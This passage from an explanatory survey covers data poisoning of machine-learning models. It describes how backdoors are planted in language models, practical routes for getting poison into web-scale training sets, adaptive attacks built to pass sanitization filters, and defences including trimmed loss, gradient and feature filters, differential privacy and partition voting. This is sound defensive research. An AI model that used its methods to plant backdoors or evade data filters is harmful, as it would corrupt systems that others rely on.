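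When Hu and colleagues reduced the poison for the rare-string trigger to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the command on 1.4% of prompts with the trigger and none without it. That is ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed, and the backdoor still rarely worked. The 1.4% figure comes from a single training run, and a run with twenty times as much poison scored lower, at 0.8%, so neither figure is precise. Because the amount of clean text never changed, the experiment also cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the data.

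It is also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that the success rate with their most effective poison rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. They expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable but lacked the resources to check. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, saw the opposite trend when they biased small models towards one company over a rival. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The experiments differ in the behaviours, model sizes and measures they used, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but they give little basis for predicting how a model a hundred times larger would behave.

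### Getting poison into the training set

All these experiments assume that the poison reaches the training set. Anthropic argues that getting it there was always the attacker's main problem, and that the exact number of documents matters less. For instance, an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer to fit in more poison.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways for an attacker to guarantee that poisoned examples enter a training set. The first was to buy expired domains. Many image datasets were only lists of web addresses with captions, so anyone who wanted the images had to download them, often years after the list came out. By then some of the domains had expired, and an attacker who bought them could serve different images under the old captions. In 2023, $60 would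 have bought enough domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million.

To find out whether people still downloaded such lists, Carlini and colleagues bought expired domains from ten datasets and logged the requests without serving any images. Over six months, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. They also trained a model on a copy of LAION-400M in which they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of cases.

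Their second route was Wikipedia. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but model developers train on periodic snapshots, which include any vandalism present when a page is copied. The English snapshots began on fixed dates and copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could work out when a given page would be copied and edit it just beforehand. Carlini and colleagues conservatively estimated that an attacker could change 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way. Zhang and colleagues calculate that those changes would amount to about 0.27% of the training data for OLMo, an open language model.

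These findings describe the situation in 2022 and 2023, and some of it has changed. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the ten datasets adopted their scheme for integrity checks. The scheme compares a cryptographic fingerprint of each downloaded file with one the maintainers recorded earlier, so a substituted image fails, but so does an image changed harmlessly, such as by resizing. Three large datasets published after the first warning still came without fingerprints. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues recommended copying pages in random order or holding back recent edits until moderators have had time to review them.

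Fingerprints do not help if the poison is on a page when a crawler first copies it. Graf and colleagues examined this possibility for comment sections, where strangers can add text to other people's websites. They estimated the chance that a planted comment would end up in a training set as a product of three probabilities:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

The first factor is the share of pages with comments in a sample of about 180,000 from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The second is the share of comments that remain after software extracts a page's text, and the third is the share of those pages that pass the filters for length, language and quality. At this rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and consider it feasible with automated posting. They ruled out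 online advertisements because crawlers don't save the text of the adverts.

The estimate probably overstates an attacker's chances. Graf and colleagues inserted their comments into saved copies of pages, to avoid harming real sites, so they did not test whether moderators or spam filters would have blocked them. Their comments were also short, readable questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words. The 250 documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, most of them random, and a quality filter might well treat such documents differently. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In one test, rewriting removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. Poison that reads like ordinary prose therefore has a better chance of getting in, but the 250-document result came from gibberish.

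### Poisoning outside the laboratory

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison a dataset. They searched two large image datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. The only match belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. This is weak evidence of safety, since it covers one method and two datasets. However, the researchers also knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset by any method.

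The publicly released Gaperon language models acquired language-switching backdoors during pretraining, according to *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026). Their developers deliberately added these backdoors as harmless material for safety research.

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that artists can use to poison image generators. It makes small changes to pictures so that a model trained on them learns the wrong association for a word, for example generating cats when a user asks for dogs. In experiments, fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt a single concept in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator. Many artists have downloaded the tool since its release in January 2024, but that does not show that any commercial model has learned from the altered pictures.

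The same caution applies to Poison Fountain, a campaign described in *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* (*The Register*, 2026). Its organisers ask website owners to add links that lead AI companies' crawlers to corrupted training material. The campaign shows that people are willing to poison training data openly, but not that they have damaged a particular model.

The Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian claims, is a more ambiguous case. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network in about a third of its tests. Many chatbots search the web while answering, a process called retrieval, and can repeat what they find without having learned it in training. The report therefore doesn't prove that the network poisoned the models' training data, although some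 commentators took it as proof. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found such claims in only about 5% of the answers they collected. References to the network appeared mostly on obscure questions with few better sources. If retrieval is the cause, the training data and the parameters may be clean, and the remedy is to change which sources the chatbot searches.

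## Can training find poisoned examples and discount them?

A developer whose training set has been poisoned usually doesn't know which examples are bad or how many there are. Some defences look for them using quantities that training already produces, such as an example's loss, gradient or features, or how quickly the model learns it. Each defence assumes that poisoned examples stand out on one of these measures, so that the developer can remove them or train the model to disregard them. Many attacks fit one of these assumptions, but no single assumption fits every attack, and two of the defences below make opposite assumptions.

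### Dropping the examples that fit worst

A mislabelled example often has a high loss, because the rule that fits the rest of the data gets it wrong. Trimmed loss, an idea that statisticians have used since the 1980s, takes advantage of this. Instead of minimising the loss over all n examples, the learner chooses both the parameters θ and a set S of examples to

minimise Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ ) over the examples i in S, where S must contain a share q of the data.

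Trying every possible subset S would take far too long. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, therefore alternate between two easier steps, fitting the model and selecting the share q of examples with the lowest losses for the next fit. Each round recomputes the loss of every example, so a clean one dropped by mistake can return.

To illustrate the procedure, suppose a model predicts the same number θ for every example and the loss is the squared error, so the best fit is the average. There are ten training values, the last two are poisoned, and the learner keeps eight (q = 80%).

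| Example | Value | Loss in round 1 (θ = 5.4) | Loss in round 2 (θ = 4.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 29.2 | 22.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 19.4 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 2 | 11.6 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 3 | 5.8 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 7 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 9 (poison) | 10 | 21.2 | 27.6 |
| 10 (poison) | 16 | 112.4 | 126.6 |

The average of all ten values is 5.4. Examples 10 and 1 have the highest losses, so round 1 drops example 10, which is poisoned, and example 1, which is clean. The other eight average 4.75. Measured against that average, example 9 has a higher loss than example 1, so round 2 drops both poisoned examples, 9 and 10, and restores example 1. The remaining eight examples are the clean data, which average 3.5, and further rounds change nothing.

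Shen and Sanghavi prove a similar result for linear models. If the learner drops more examples than are bad, and the share of clean examples is large enough, each round at least halves the distance to the true parameters, apart from an error that comes from noise in the clean data and does not vanish as the data grow. They also assume that the attacker corrupts the outputs y but not the inputs x, so the proof does not cover clean-label poisoning.

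In a test on CIFAR-10, 30% of the images in each class were given the same wrong label. A network trained on all the data reached 73.5% accuracy, one trained with trimming reached 87.1%, and one trained on only the clean images reached 90.7%. The developer has to guess how much data to discard, and discarding too much can lower accuracy. On a small set of handwritten digits with 10% bad labels, discarding 25% of the data gave 90.6% accuracy, compared with 92.4% with no defence.

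Backdoors are harder to remove by trimming, because a model with spare capacity can fit the poisoned examples too. In Manoj and Blum's two-input example, the poison ends up with zero loss, so trimming would never remove it. Shen and Sanghavi avoid this by measuring losses early in training, before the network has fitted everything. They planted 250 stamped and mislabelled images in CIFAR-10, ran four short rounds of training and trimming, and then trained fully on the 98% of images that remained. In four tests, the attack success rate fell from 96–98% to 0.1–1.3%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. Without the short rounds, the defence performed poorly.

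### Poisons made to pass inspection

These tests used attacks that took no account of the defence. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed adaptive attacks against five common filters, all protecting linear classifiers. The filters remove examples that

- lie far from the average of their class,
- lie far from it along the line joining the two class averages,
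- have a high loss under a model trained on all the data,
- lie far outside the few directions in which most of the data vary, or
- lie far from their fifth-nearest neighbour.

With the defences in place, adding 3% poisoned data raised the error from 3% to 24% for a spam filter trained on emails from the Enron corporation. On a set of film reviews, error rose from 12% to 29%. None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the defences.

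Their attacks place many poisons at the same few points. A poison surrounded by copies of itself has near neighbours, so the last filter accepts it. Against an SVM with two classes, poisons at just two distinct points can do as much damage as any more scattered attack. To get past the other filters, the attacker treats each filter's threshold as a constraint and looks for the most damaging poisons that satisfy all the constraints.

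One version of the attack also shows how poison can have a low loss. The attacker first picks "decoy" parameters, which misclassify many test examples but fit the training data fairly well, and then computes poisons that fit these parameters and pull training towards them. After training, the poisons have low losses, and the examples with high losses are likely to be clean ones that the model now gets wrong, so trimming would remove good data.

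Koh and colleagues also found that stronger regularisation, which keeps a model's weights small, can make these attacks worse. This is compatible with Manoj and Blum's result that a cap on the weights can prevent a backdoor, because the two attacks have different aims. The spare capacity that makes backdoors possible also limits the damage from availability poisoning, because the model can fit a few odd points without changing its other answers.

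The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test set and the whole training procedure. Few real attackers know that much. The results show that the filters cannot guarantee protection, though an attacker who knew less might do less damage.

### Following the gradients

A poison can hide its position and its loss, but to change the model it still has to pull on the parameters. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, look for that pull. At the end of ordinary training the gradients of all the examples add up to roughly zero. If poisons make up a share ρ of the data, their average gradient must therefore cancel that of the clean examples, which gives

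average poison gradient = −( (1 − ρ)/ρ ) · average clean gradient.

At ρ = 1%, the poisons' average gradient is 99 times as large as the clean examples' average. Individual clean examples may also have large gradients, but these point in many directions and mostly cancel out. The poisons' gradients must have a large component in a common direction.

Sever fits a model and computes each example's gradient gᵢ at the fitted parameters. It subtracts the average gradient ḡ and finds the direction v in which the results vary most (the top singular vector of the matrix whose rows are gᵢ − ḡ). Each example then gets the score

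τᵢ = ( (gᵢ − ḡ) · v )².

The learner removes the examples with the highest scores, refits and repeats.

Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 9/10, Sever ends at parameters where the gradient of the true loss is no larger than about γ + Cσ√ρ, where γ measures how imprecisely the underlying learner minimises its loss, σ² bounds the variance of the clean gradients in every direction, and C is a constant. The number of parameters, d, does not appear in the bound. Simpler filters tolerate only a share of poison on the order of 1/√d, or about 1.4% for a spam filter with 5,116 word features.

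The guarantee concerns the loss on clean data, which a backdoor barely affects, so it is relevant mainly to availability poisoning.

In the first experiment, models predicted the activity of drug compounds from 410 features. The poisoned examples cancelled the influence of the real data, so that an undefended model would predict zero for everything. With 10% poison, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the other defences and 1.23 for training without poison. Most of the simpler filters did worse than no filter, because they removed mainly good data and left the poison with more influence.

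On the Enron emails, Diakonikolas and colleagues used the attack method of Koh and colleagues with 96 settings. At 1% poison, Sever's error was at most 7.3%, while the worst cases for the other defences ranged from 13.4% to 20.5%. At 3% poison, Sever's error reached 13.5%. In a few of these attacks, the model classified some poisons correctly after the first fit, which gave them a gradient of zero. Sever could detect them only after other poisons had been removed. A third round of filtering reduced the error in those cases to at most 7.4%.

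Sever therefore defends fairly well against the attacks on older filters. But Diakonikolas and colleagues only tuned the settings of an existing attack on the spam filter. They did not design a new attack to get past the gradient test, and a fully adaptive attack of that kind might do better.

### Looking at the network's features

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) applies nearly the same calculation to a network's features to detect backdoor examples. A backdoored image classifier may label both a bird and a plane stamped with the trigger as "bird", but for different reasons. Training favours features that amplify the trigger, because the trigger predicts the label so well. The stamped images may therefore stand apart in the features even when they don't in the pixels.

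The defender first trains a network on all the data, poison included. For each class, the defender then takes these steps:

1. Compute the features φ(xᵢ) of every example in the class and subtract their average.
2. Find the direction v in which the centred features vary most.
3. Score each example by the square of its centred features' component along v.
4. Remove the highest scores, numbering 1.5 times the most poisons the defender expects.

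Finally, the defender trains a new network from scratch on what is left.

Tran and colleagues give a condition under which the scores separate the two groups. Let ρ be the poisoned share of the class, μ_clean and μ_poison the average features of each group, and σ² a bound on the variance within either group in any direction. The method works if

‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ²/ρ.

"Works" means that some threshold score has fewer than a share ρ of the clean examples above it and fewer than a share ρ of the poisons below it. The gap between the two groups' averages adds ρ(1 − ρ)‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² to the variance along the line joining them. If this is large enough, v points close to that line. It is sufficient for the averages to be about 7.7σ apart when 10% of a class is poisoned, or about 24.5σ apart when 1% is. The second distance is larger because fewer poisons add less variance. This condition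 is not necessary, and its constant is not the best possible.

The tests used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, with a single pixel, an X or an L as the trigger. In the main results for eight pairs of classes, filtering left at most 7 of 500 poisons. With 250 poisons, it left none in four cases and 57 in the worst case, where the original backdoor had worked on only 74% of triggered images. After retraining, the network gave triggered images the attacker's label at a rate within one percentage point of that for a network trained on clean data. Scores computed from raw pixels did not reveal the poison.

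The filter also discards many clean images. As written, the algorithm removes the same number of images from every class, so a defender who suspects 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 removes 7,500, or about 15% of the data.

Spectral signatures are still used on newer kinds of model. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies them to models trained on program code. Without a defence, all the attacks in that study succeeded every time, even at a poisoning rate of 1%.

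*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes a method in which the defender looks for a separate group of poisoned examples within a class, rather than a single direction. The defender takes the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, sorts them by class, compresses them to ten dimensions and splits each class into two clusters. This produces two clusters even for a clean class, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poison.

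Chen and colleagues tried three tests for poisoned classes. The first two checked whether a class split unevenly into clusters and whether those clusters were unusually well separated. Neither sign was reliable in their results. For example, a class of road signs with 30% poison split 29 to 71, while a clean class of digits split 30 to 70. The third test worked best. It retrained the model without the suspect cluster, then used the new model to classify that cluster. The model mostly gave clean images their own label and poisoned images the label of the class from which the attacker had taken them.

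With 10% of each digit class poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. Detection was perfect on road signs and on film reviews. The poisoned reviews were positive reviews labelled negative, with the signature "travelerthehorse" at the end as the trigger. After finding the poisoned digits, Chen and colleagues corrected the labels and continued training. This removed the backdoor in 14 passes through the relabelled examples, whereas retraining from scratch took 80 passes through the full data set.

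Some of the experiments involved several attacks at once. The main digit test poisoned every class so that the model would read each stamped digit as the next one. Another test merged 7s, 8s and 9s into a single class and poisoned it with stamped 4s, 5s and 6s. Clustering still separated clean from poisoned images with 99.9% accuracy. But all of these attacks used stamped, mislabelled images, so the tests do not show what would happen if attackers mixed very different techniques in one training set.

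### Examples that the model learns too quickly

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, start from the opposite assumption to trimming, that poisoned examples have unusually low losses. A model needs many features to recognise a bird but may need only one to recognise a fixed trigger. When they poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks, the loss always fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones, and for six of the attacks it was almost zero on the poisoned images after two passes through the data.

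Filtering out the lowest losses directly does not work well. Some poisons still have high losses early on, and many clean images have low ones later. Anti-Backdoor Learning widens the gap during the first 20 passes by replacing the usual loss ℓ with

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ, with γ = 0.5.

When an example's loss is above γ, training lowers it as usual. When the loss is below γ, the sign flips and training pushes it back up. The losses of clean examples tend to hover around γ, but the trigger is so easy to learn that the losses of poisoned examples still fall below it. The defender then sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest losses. In a test with *BadNets* triggers on CIFAR-10, all of the images set aside were poisoned, compared with 26% when training used the ordinary loss.

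After 60 further passes of ordinary training, the last 20 passes minimise

(average loss on the other examples) − (average loss on the examples set aside).

The minus sign makes the network unlearn the link between the trigger and the attacker's label. The poisoned examples share that link, so unlearning it on a few can disable it for all of them. In these tests the 1% contains only a tenth of the poison, so deleting it leaves the rest in the training data. When Li and colleagues deleted the same 1% and retrained from scratch, the *BadNets* attack still succeeded every time, whereas unlearning cut its success rate to 3%.

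Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average success rate fell from 97.7% to 7.7%, and clean accuracy rose slightly, from 83.6% to 84.8%. The results were similar on traffic signs and on a subset of ImageNet. Attacks that spread the trigger over the whole image were harder to remove. Blending in a second pattern still worked 16% of the time, and a trigger that varied from image to image worked 18%. An attack that combined ordinary features of several images worked 30%. The method sets aside and unlearns 1% of the data even when none of it is poisoned, which lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.7 percentage points.

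Li and colleagues point out that a trigger the network learns easily is easy to isolate, while one it learns slowly tends to work less well or need more poison. They acknowledge that an adaptive attacker might keep the loss on poisoned examples high, but they did not test such an attack, and they say that nobody had shown how to do it without controlling the training process.

### High loss or low loss?

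Trimming and Anti-Backdoor Learning rest on opposite predictions about backdoors, and experiments support both. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the small range of attacks that Shen and Sanghavi tried, all of which used simple stamped triggers. That cannot be the whole explanation, because *BadNets* triggers are also simple stamps, and the network learned them quickly in Li and colleagues' own experiments.

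The amount of poison probably matters too. Shen and Sanghavi used 250 poisoned images, or about 0.5% of the data, while Li and colleagues used 10%. Li and colleagues found that the loss on *BadNets* poisons fell faster as the poisons' share of the data rose from 1% to 10%. When few training images carry the trigger, their loss may at first stay high, like that of mislabelled images, and fall only later, once the network learns to link the trigger to the label.

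Trimming therefore suits mislabelled data without a trigger and perhaps small numbers of mislabelled, stamped images, provided the defender acts early. Anti-Backdoor Learning suits strong triggers that appear many times. Using the wrong method could be harmful. Trimming would keep the poisons and drop difficult clean examples if the trigger were strong, while Anti-Backdoor Learning would tend to isolate and then unlearn easy clean examples if the attack used flipped labels.

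Targeted poisons like those in *Witches' Brew* may have neither unusually high nor unusually low losses. They carry correct labels and share no visible pattern, and the attack does not require their losses to be extreme.

### Correct labels and small numbers

Clean-label poisons can also evade the feature-based methods. Chen and colleagues argued in 2018 that an attacker could not easily make poisons look like clean members of the target class inside the network without giving up a convenient trigger. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) then described correctly labelled poisons that lay close to the clean images in feature space. In its test, the defender knew which class contained the poison and flagged 135 of 800 images, more than enough to cover all 100 poisons. For most pairs of classes, spectral signatures still found none of them.

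Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they compared methods. Spectral signatures and activation clustering identified poisons well for two attacks with simple triggers and poorly for four others, two of which were clean-label. Their own method cut the success rate of both clean-label attacks to below 0.1%, and did the same for a version of the feature-collision attack in *Poison Frogs*. But they poisoned 5,000 images for that version, whereas the original attack worked with 50 or fewer, so the result is weak evidence that their method would work against a handful of clean-label poisons.

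*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) mentions deep k-nearest neighbours, a defence against feature collision. It compares each training example's label with those of its neighbours in feature space. A poisoned image labelled "dog" stands out if its neighbours are labelled "fish". But if the attacker places enough poisons around the same target, they become one another's neighbours and may outnumber the fish images.

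Every method here is weaker when there are few poisons. To meet Tran and colleagues' condition, a single poison in a class of 5,000 would have to lie about 173σ from the clean average. Li and colleagues note that two of their attacks can succeed with only 50 or 100 poisons. Their method sets aside 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 images, so in those attacks at least 400 of the images would be clean, and the network would unlearn mostly good data. The smallest share of poison they tested the full method on was 1%.

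Larger training sets make this worse, because the distance from the clean average at which poisons are guaranteed to be detected grows as their share of the data shrinks. If the clean data grow a hundredfold and the number of poisons stays the same, that distance grows tenfold. The attacker may need few or no extra poisons for the larger set, as Souly and colleagues found for a simple backdoor in language models.

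### When a trigger looks like a natural feature

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that no filter can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature without some assumption about the structure of the clean data.

In a set of animal photographs, 1% of the cats might sit beside a red ball while no other animal does. An attacker may have added those pictures so that a red ball makes the network answer "cat", or cat owners may like to photograph their pets with toys. The training set could be identical in both cases, so an algorithm that uses only the training set must flag the pictures as poisoned in both cases or in neither, and it will be wrong in one of them.

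*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports patterns that act like triggers in networks that nobody had poisoned. Applying activation clustering to sets of images with these patterns produced separation scores that overlapped with those for purely clean sets. Many clean sets scored higher than sets that contained the triggers.

Detection may still be possible despite this result, since defenders often know something about their data. Khaddaj and colleagues examine the assumptions behind existing defences, many of them unstated, and propose their own, that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. They state this formally and derive a detection method from it. The idea is somewhat similar to Anti-Backdoor Learning, which looks for whatever the network learns fastest. The assumption is reasonable for an attacker who wants a trigger that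 works nearly every time.

An attacker can violate the assumption by accepting a less reliable trigger. A clean dataset can also violate it by having a very strong feature of its own, such as a photographer's watermark that appears on only one class. Targeted poisoning does not have to create a common feature. A defender who cannot rely on any such assumption can instead limit the influence of every example, using differential privacy or voting among separately trained models.

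## Can training limit what any single example can do?

Differentially private training adds noise during training, which makes the finished model depend very little on any one example. Partition-and-vote methods train many models on separate pieces of the data, so each example affects only one of them. Both come with proofs that hold against any attack, including new ones, as long as the number of poisoned examples stays below a limit.

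### Clipping gradients and adding noise

Differential privacy is a property of a randomised learning algorithm, and its original purpose was to protect the people whose records are in the training data. Let M(D) be the model that algorithm M produces from training set D. The algorithm is (ε_DP, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one example, and for any set S of possible models,

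P( M(D′) ∈ S ) ≤ e^(ε_DP) · P( M(D) ∈ S ) + δ.

The privacy budget ε_DP bounds how much one example can change the probability of any outcome, and δ is a small allowance for exceeding that bound. If both are near zero, studying the model reveals almost nothing about whether a particular record was in the training data. For the same reason, a poisoner who contributes one example can hardly change the model.

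The usual method for neural networks is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Abadi and colleagues proposed in 2016. At each step, the algorithm computes the gradient gᵢ of every example in the batch separately and shortens any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit C:

clipped gᵢ = gᵢ · min( 1, C/‖gᵢ‖ ).

It then adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise with standard deviation σC to each coordinate of the sum, and divides by the batch size. With C = 1 and batches of 100, a poison whose gradient has length 50 contributes at most 0.01 to the average, compared with 0.5 in ordinary training, and the noise helps to hide that smaller contribution.

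### From one poison to many

The definition covers a change of one example, but most attackers insert more. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, extended the guarantee to k poisons by changing the clean training set into the poisoned one in k steps, one example at a time. Each step multiplies the probability of an outcome by at most e^(ε_DP), so if δ is ignored,

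P( M(poisoned data) ∈ S ) ≤ e^(k·ε_DP) · P( M(clean data) ∈ S ).

This property is called group privacy. S can be any set of models, such as those that label a certain photograph of a fish as "dog" or those that respond to a certain trigger, so the bound covers availability, targeted and backdoor attacks.

The protection depends on the product k·ε_DP. Suppose that training on clean data produces a model that gives the wrong answer for the fish in 1% of runs, and the attacker changes ten examples (k = 10). At ε_DP = 0.1, the multiplier is e¹, or about 2.7, so the attack succeeds in at most 2.7% of runs. At ε_DP = 1, the multiplier is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the bound is far above 100% and provides no limit. Applying the same inequality to the correct answer gives a slightly better bound, but it still allows the attack to succeed in 99.996% of runs.

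By the same formula, an attacker needs at least (ln 50)/ε_DP poisons to raise the chance of a wrong answer from 1% to 50%. That means at least 40 poisons at ε_DP = 0.1, but only 4 at ε_DP = 1.

The δ term weakens the guarantee further, and DP-SGD always has one because its noise is normally distributed. Ten changes to the training set add about 16δ to the bound at ε_DP = 0.1 and about 12,800δ at ε_DP = 1. Ma and colleagues also show that when δ = 0, no number of poisoned examples can reduce the attacker's expected loss to zero, but when δ is above zero, a finite number might.

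### Attacks do less than the bound allows

Ma and colleagues tested their bound by attacking differentially private versions of logistic and ridge regression. In one experiment, the model used the records of 310 orthopaedic patients to predict whether a patient's vertebrae were abnormal, with ε_DP = 0.1. The attacker chose ten similar patients with abnormal vertebrae and tried to have them classified as normal. By altering between 20 and 100 records, the attacker brought the average loss on the wrong label below 0.69, the loss when a model gives both labels equal probability. The privacy guarantee does not rule this out, since e^(k·ε_DP) is about 22,000 when k, the number of altered records, is 100.

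Ma and colleagues found, though, that their attacks achieved less than the bound permitted in every experiment. They suggest two reasons. The bound assumes only that the learner is private, so a bound for a specific learner might be tighter. Their attacks may also have been too weak.

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, used DP-SGD at settings that gave no meaningful privacy. They found that poisons often produce larger gradients than clean examples, particularly when a developer retrains a model that already fits the clean data, so clipping gradients would reduce the poisons' influence more than that of the clean examples.

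Against the *Poison Frogs* attack with a single poisoned example, clipping alone cut the success rate from 47% to 9% for a linear model trained on shopping records, and the model lost less than a tenth of its accuracy. Without noise, ε_DP is infinite, so the privacy guarantee is empty and provides no theoretical reason to expect any protection. On CIFAR-10, clipping alone cut the success rate from 50% to 21%, but the network lost 48% of its accuracy in relative terms. A setting that included noise gave about the same protection with a relative loss of 15%.

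Clipping was much less effective when the attacker could add more poisons. On the shopping records, the attack still succeeded at least 94% of the time, though the average number of poisons it needed rose from 1.1 to 5.4. Several clipped gradients that point the same way can still add up to a large step. Strong noise reduced the success rate to 7%, but the model lost about three-quarters of its accuracy.

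The results for availability poisoning were also mixed. With random label flips equal to 40% of the clean data, clipping reduced the relative loss of accuracy from 2.8% to 1.1%. Against a stronger attack using 3,970 copies of one picture of a coat and 350 pictures of dresses, clipping did not help, and one setting increased the loss from 18% to 22%. Hong and colleagues call these poisons unrealistic. But Koh and colleagues also relied on repeated copies to get past filters, so a defender cannot assume that an attacker will avoid them.

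DP-SGD can therefore help against a few poisons even when its formal guarantee is vacuous. But these results cover only the attacks tested, and an attacker who designed poisons around the clipping limit might do better.

### A vote among separately trained models

In Levine and Feizi (2020), *Deep Partition Aggregation*, the defender limits the reach of each example instead of its gradient. The method, DPA for short, has three steps:

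1. Use a hash function, which turns each training example into a number, to sort the examples into k separate parts.
2. Train one model on each part.
3. Give a new input to all k models and return the answer with the most votes.

The hash must depend only on the example. If the developer went down a list and assigned examples to parts in turn, a poisoned example inserted at the top would move every later example to a different part and could change every model. Levine and Feizi add up an image's pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder to choose the part. Training must also produce the same model whenever the part is the same, so they sort the examples and fix the random seed before training.

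Suppose 250 models vote on a photograph, with 160 for "dog", 60 for "fish" and 30 for other classes. One added poison enters one part and can affect one model. At worst, that model switches from "dog" to "fish", which reduces the lead of 100 votes by 2. After 49 poisons in 49 different parts, the vote is at worst 111 to 109 and the answer is still "dog". A fiftieth could produce a tie at 110. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the class with the lower number, so the certificate is 50 if "dog" has the lower number and 49 if "fish" does. In general, it is

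( votes for the winner − votes for the rival − t ) / 2, rounded down,

where the rival is whichever other class gives the smallest result, and t is 1 if that class would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

The certificate counts insertions and deletions, so altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the old version is removed from one part and the new version may be assigned to another. The certificate holds even if the attacker knows the hash, the data and the training procedure, since the proof assumes that every poisoned example takes over a whole model and is placed where it does the most damage.

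The developer's data doesn't have to be clean either. If up to 49 of the examples behind this vote are poisons, removing them would not change the answer. The answer may still be wrong, because the certificate covers only whether poison can change it, and models trained on clean data also make mistakes.

For a backdoor, the certificate applies to the input with its trigger and shows that a limited number of poisons cannot have changed the answer for that input. This helps only if the trigger would not have fooled the models without poisoned training data, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out; otherwise, the attack is evasion.

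### Accuracy and certificates on CIFAR-10

More models can allow a larger certificate, up to half the number of models, but each model has less data to learn from. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. The median certificate is the largest attack for which at least half of the test images are both correctly classified and certified.

| Attack covered | Models | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
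|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any insertions or deletions | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Any insertions or deletions | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Any insertions or deletions | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| Label flips only | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| Label flips only | 250 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
| Label flips only | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |

With 250 models, the median certificate against general poisoning was only 5 poisons, so a vote as decisive as 160 to 60 was unusual. With 1,000 models, the vote was right on fewer than half of the images even without an attack, so there is no median certificate. The highest median certificate was 9 poisons, or 0.018% of the training set. The vote in that case was 70.2% accurate, while Shen and Sanghavi's network reached 90.7% when trained only on clean images.

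Nine poisons is more than the one used in the simplest *Poison Frogs* attack but far fewer than the 500 Geiping and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, an easier dataset of 60,000 handwritten digits, 1,200 models trained on about 50 images each reached 95.9% accuracy and a median certificate of 448.

The last three rows of the table assume that the attacker can change labels but not images. Each model can then learn its features from all 50,000 images without labels, and use only the labels in its own part of the data. A flipped label still affects only one model, and accuracy barely falls as the number of models grows. But the assumption excludes all clean-label attacks and all attacks that stamp a trigger on images.

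*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes a way to get larger certificates from the same idea. Finite Aggregation splits the data into smaller parts and uses each one to train several models. If each part goes to two models, a poison can affect two votes, but it can turn only one from the winner to the rival if the other model already votes for the rival. The defender knows which models share which parts, so they can often rule out the worst case that DPA has to assume. This takes more training than DPA because every example is used several times.

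### Random labels, random samples and noisy images

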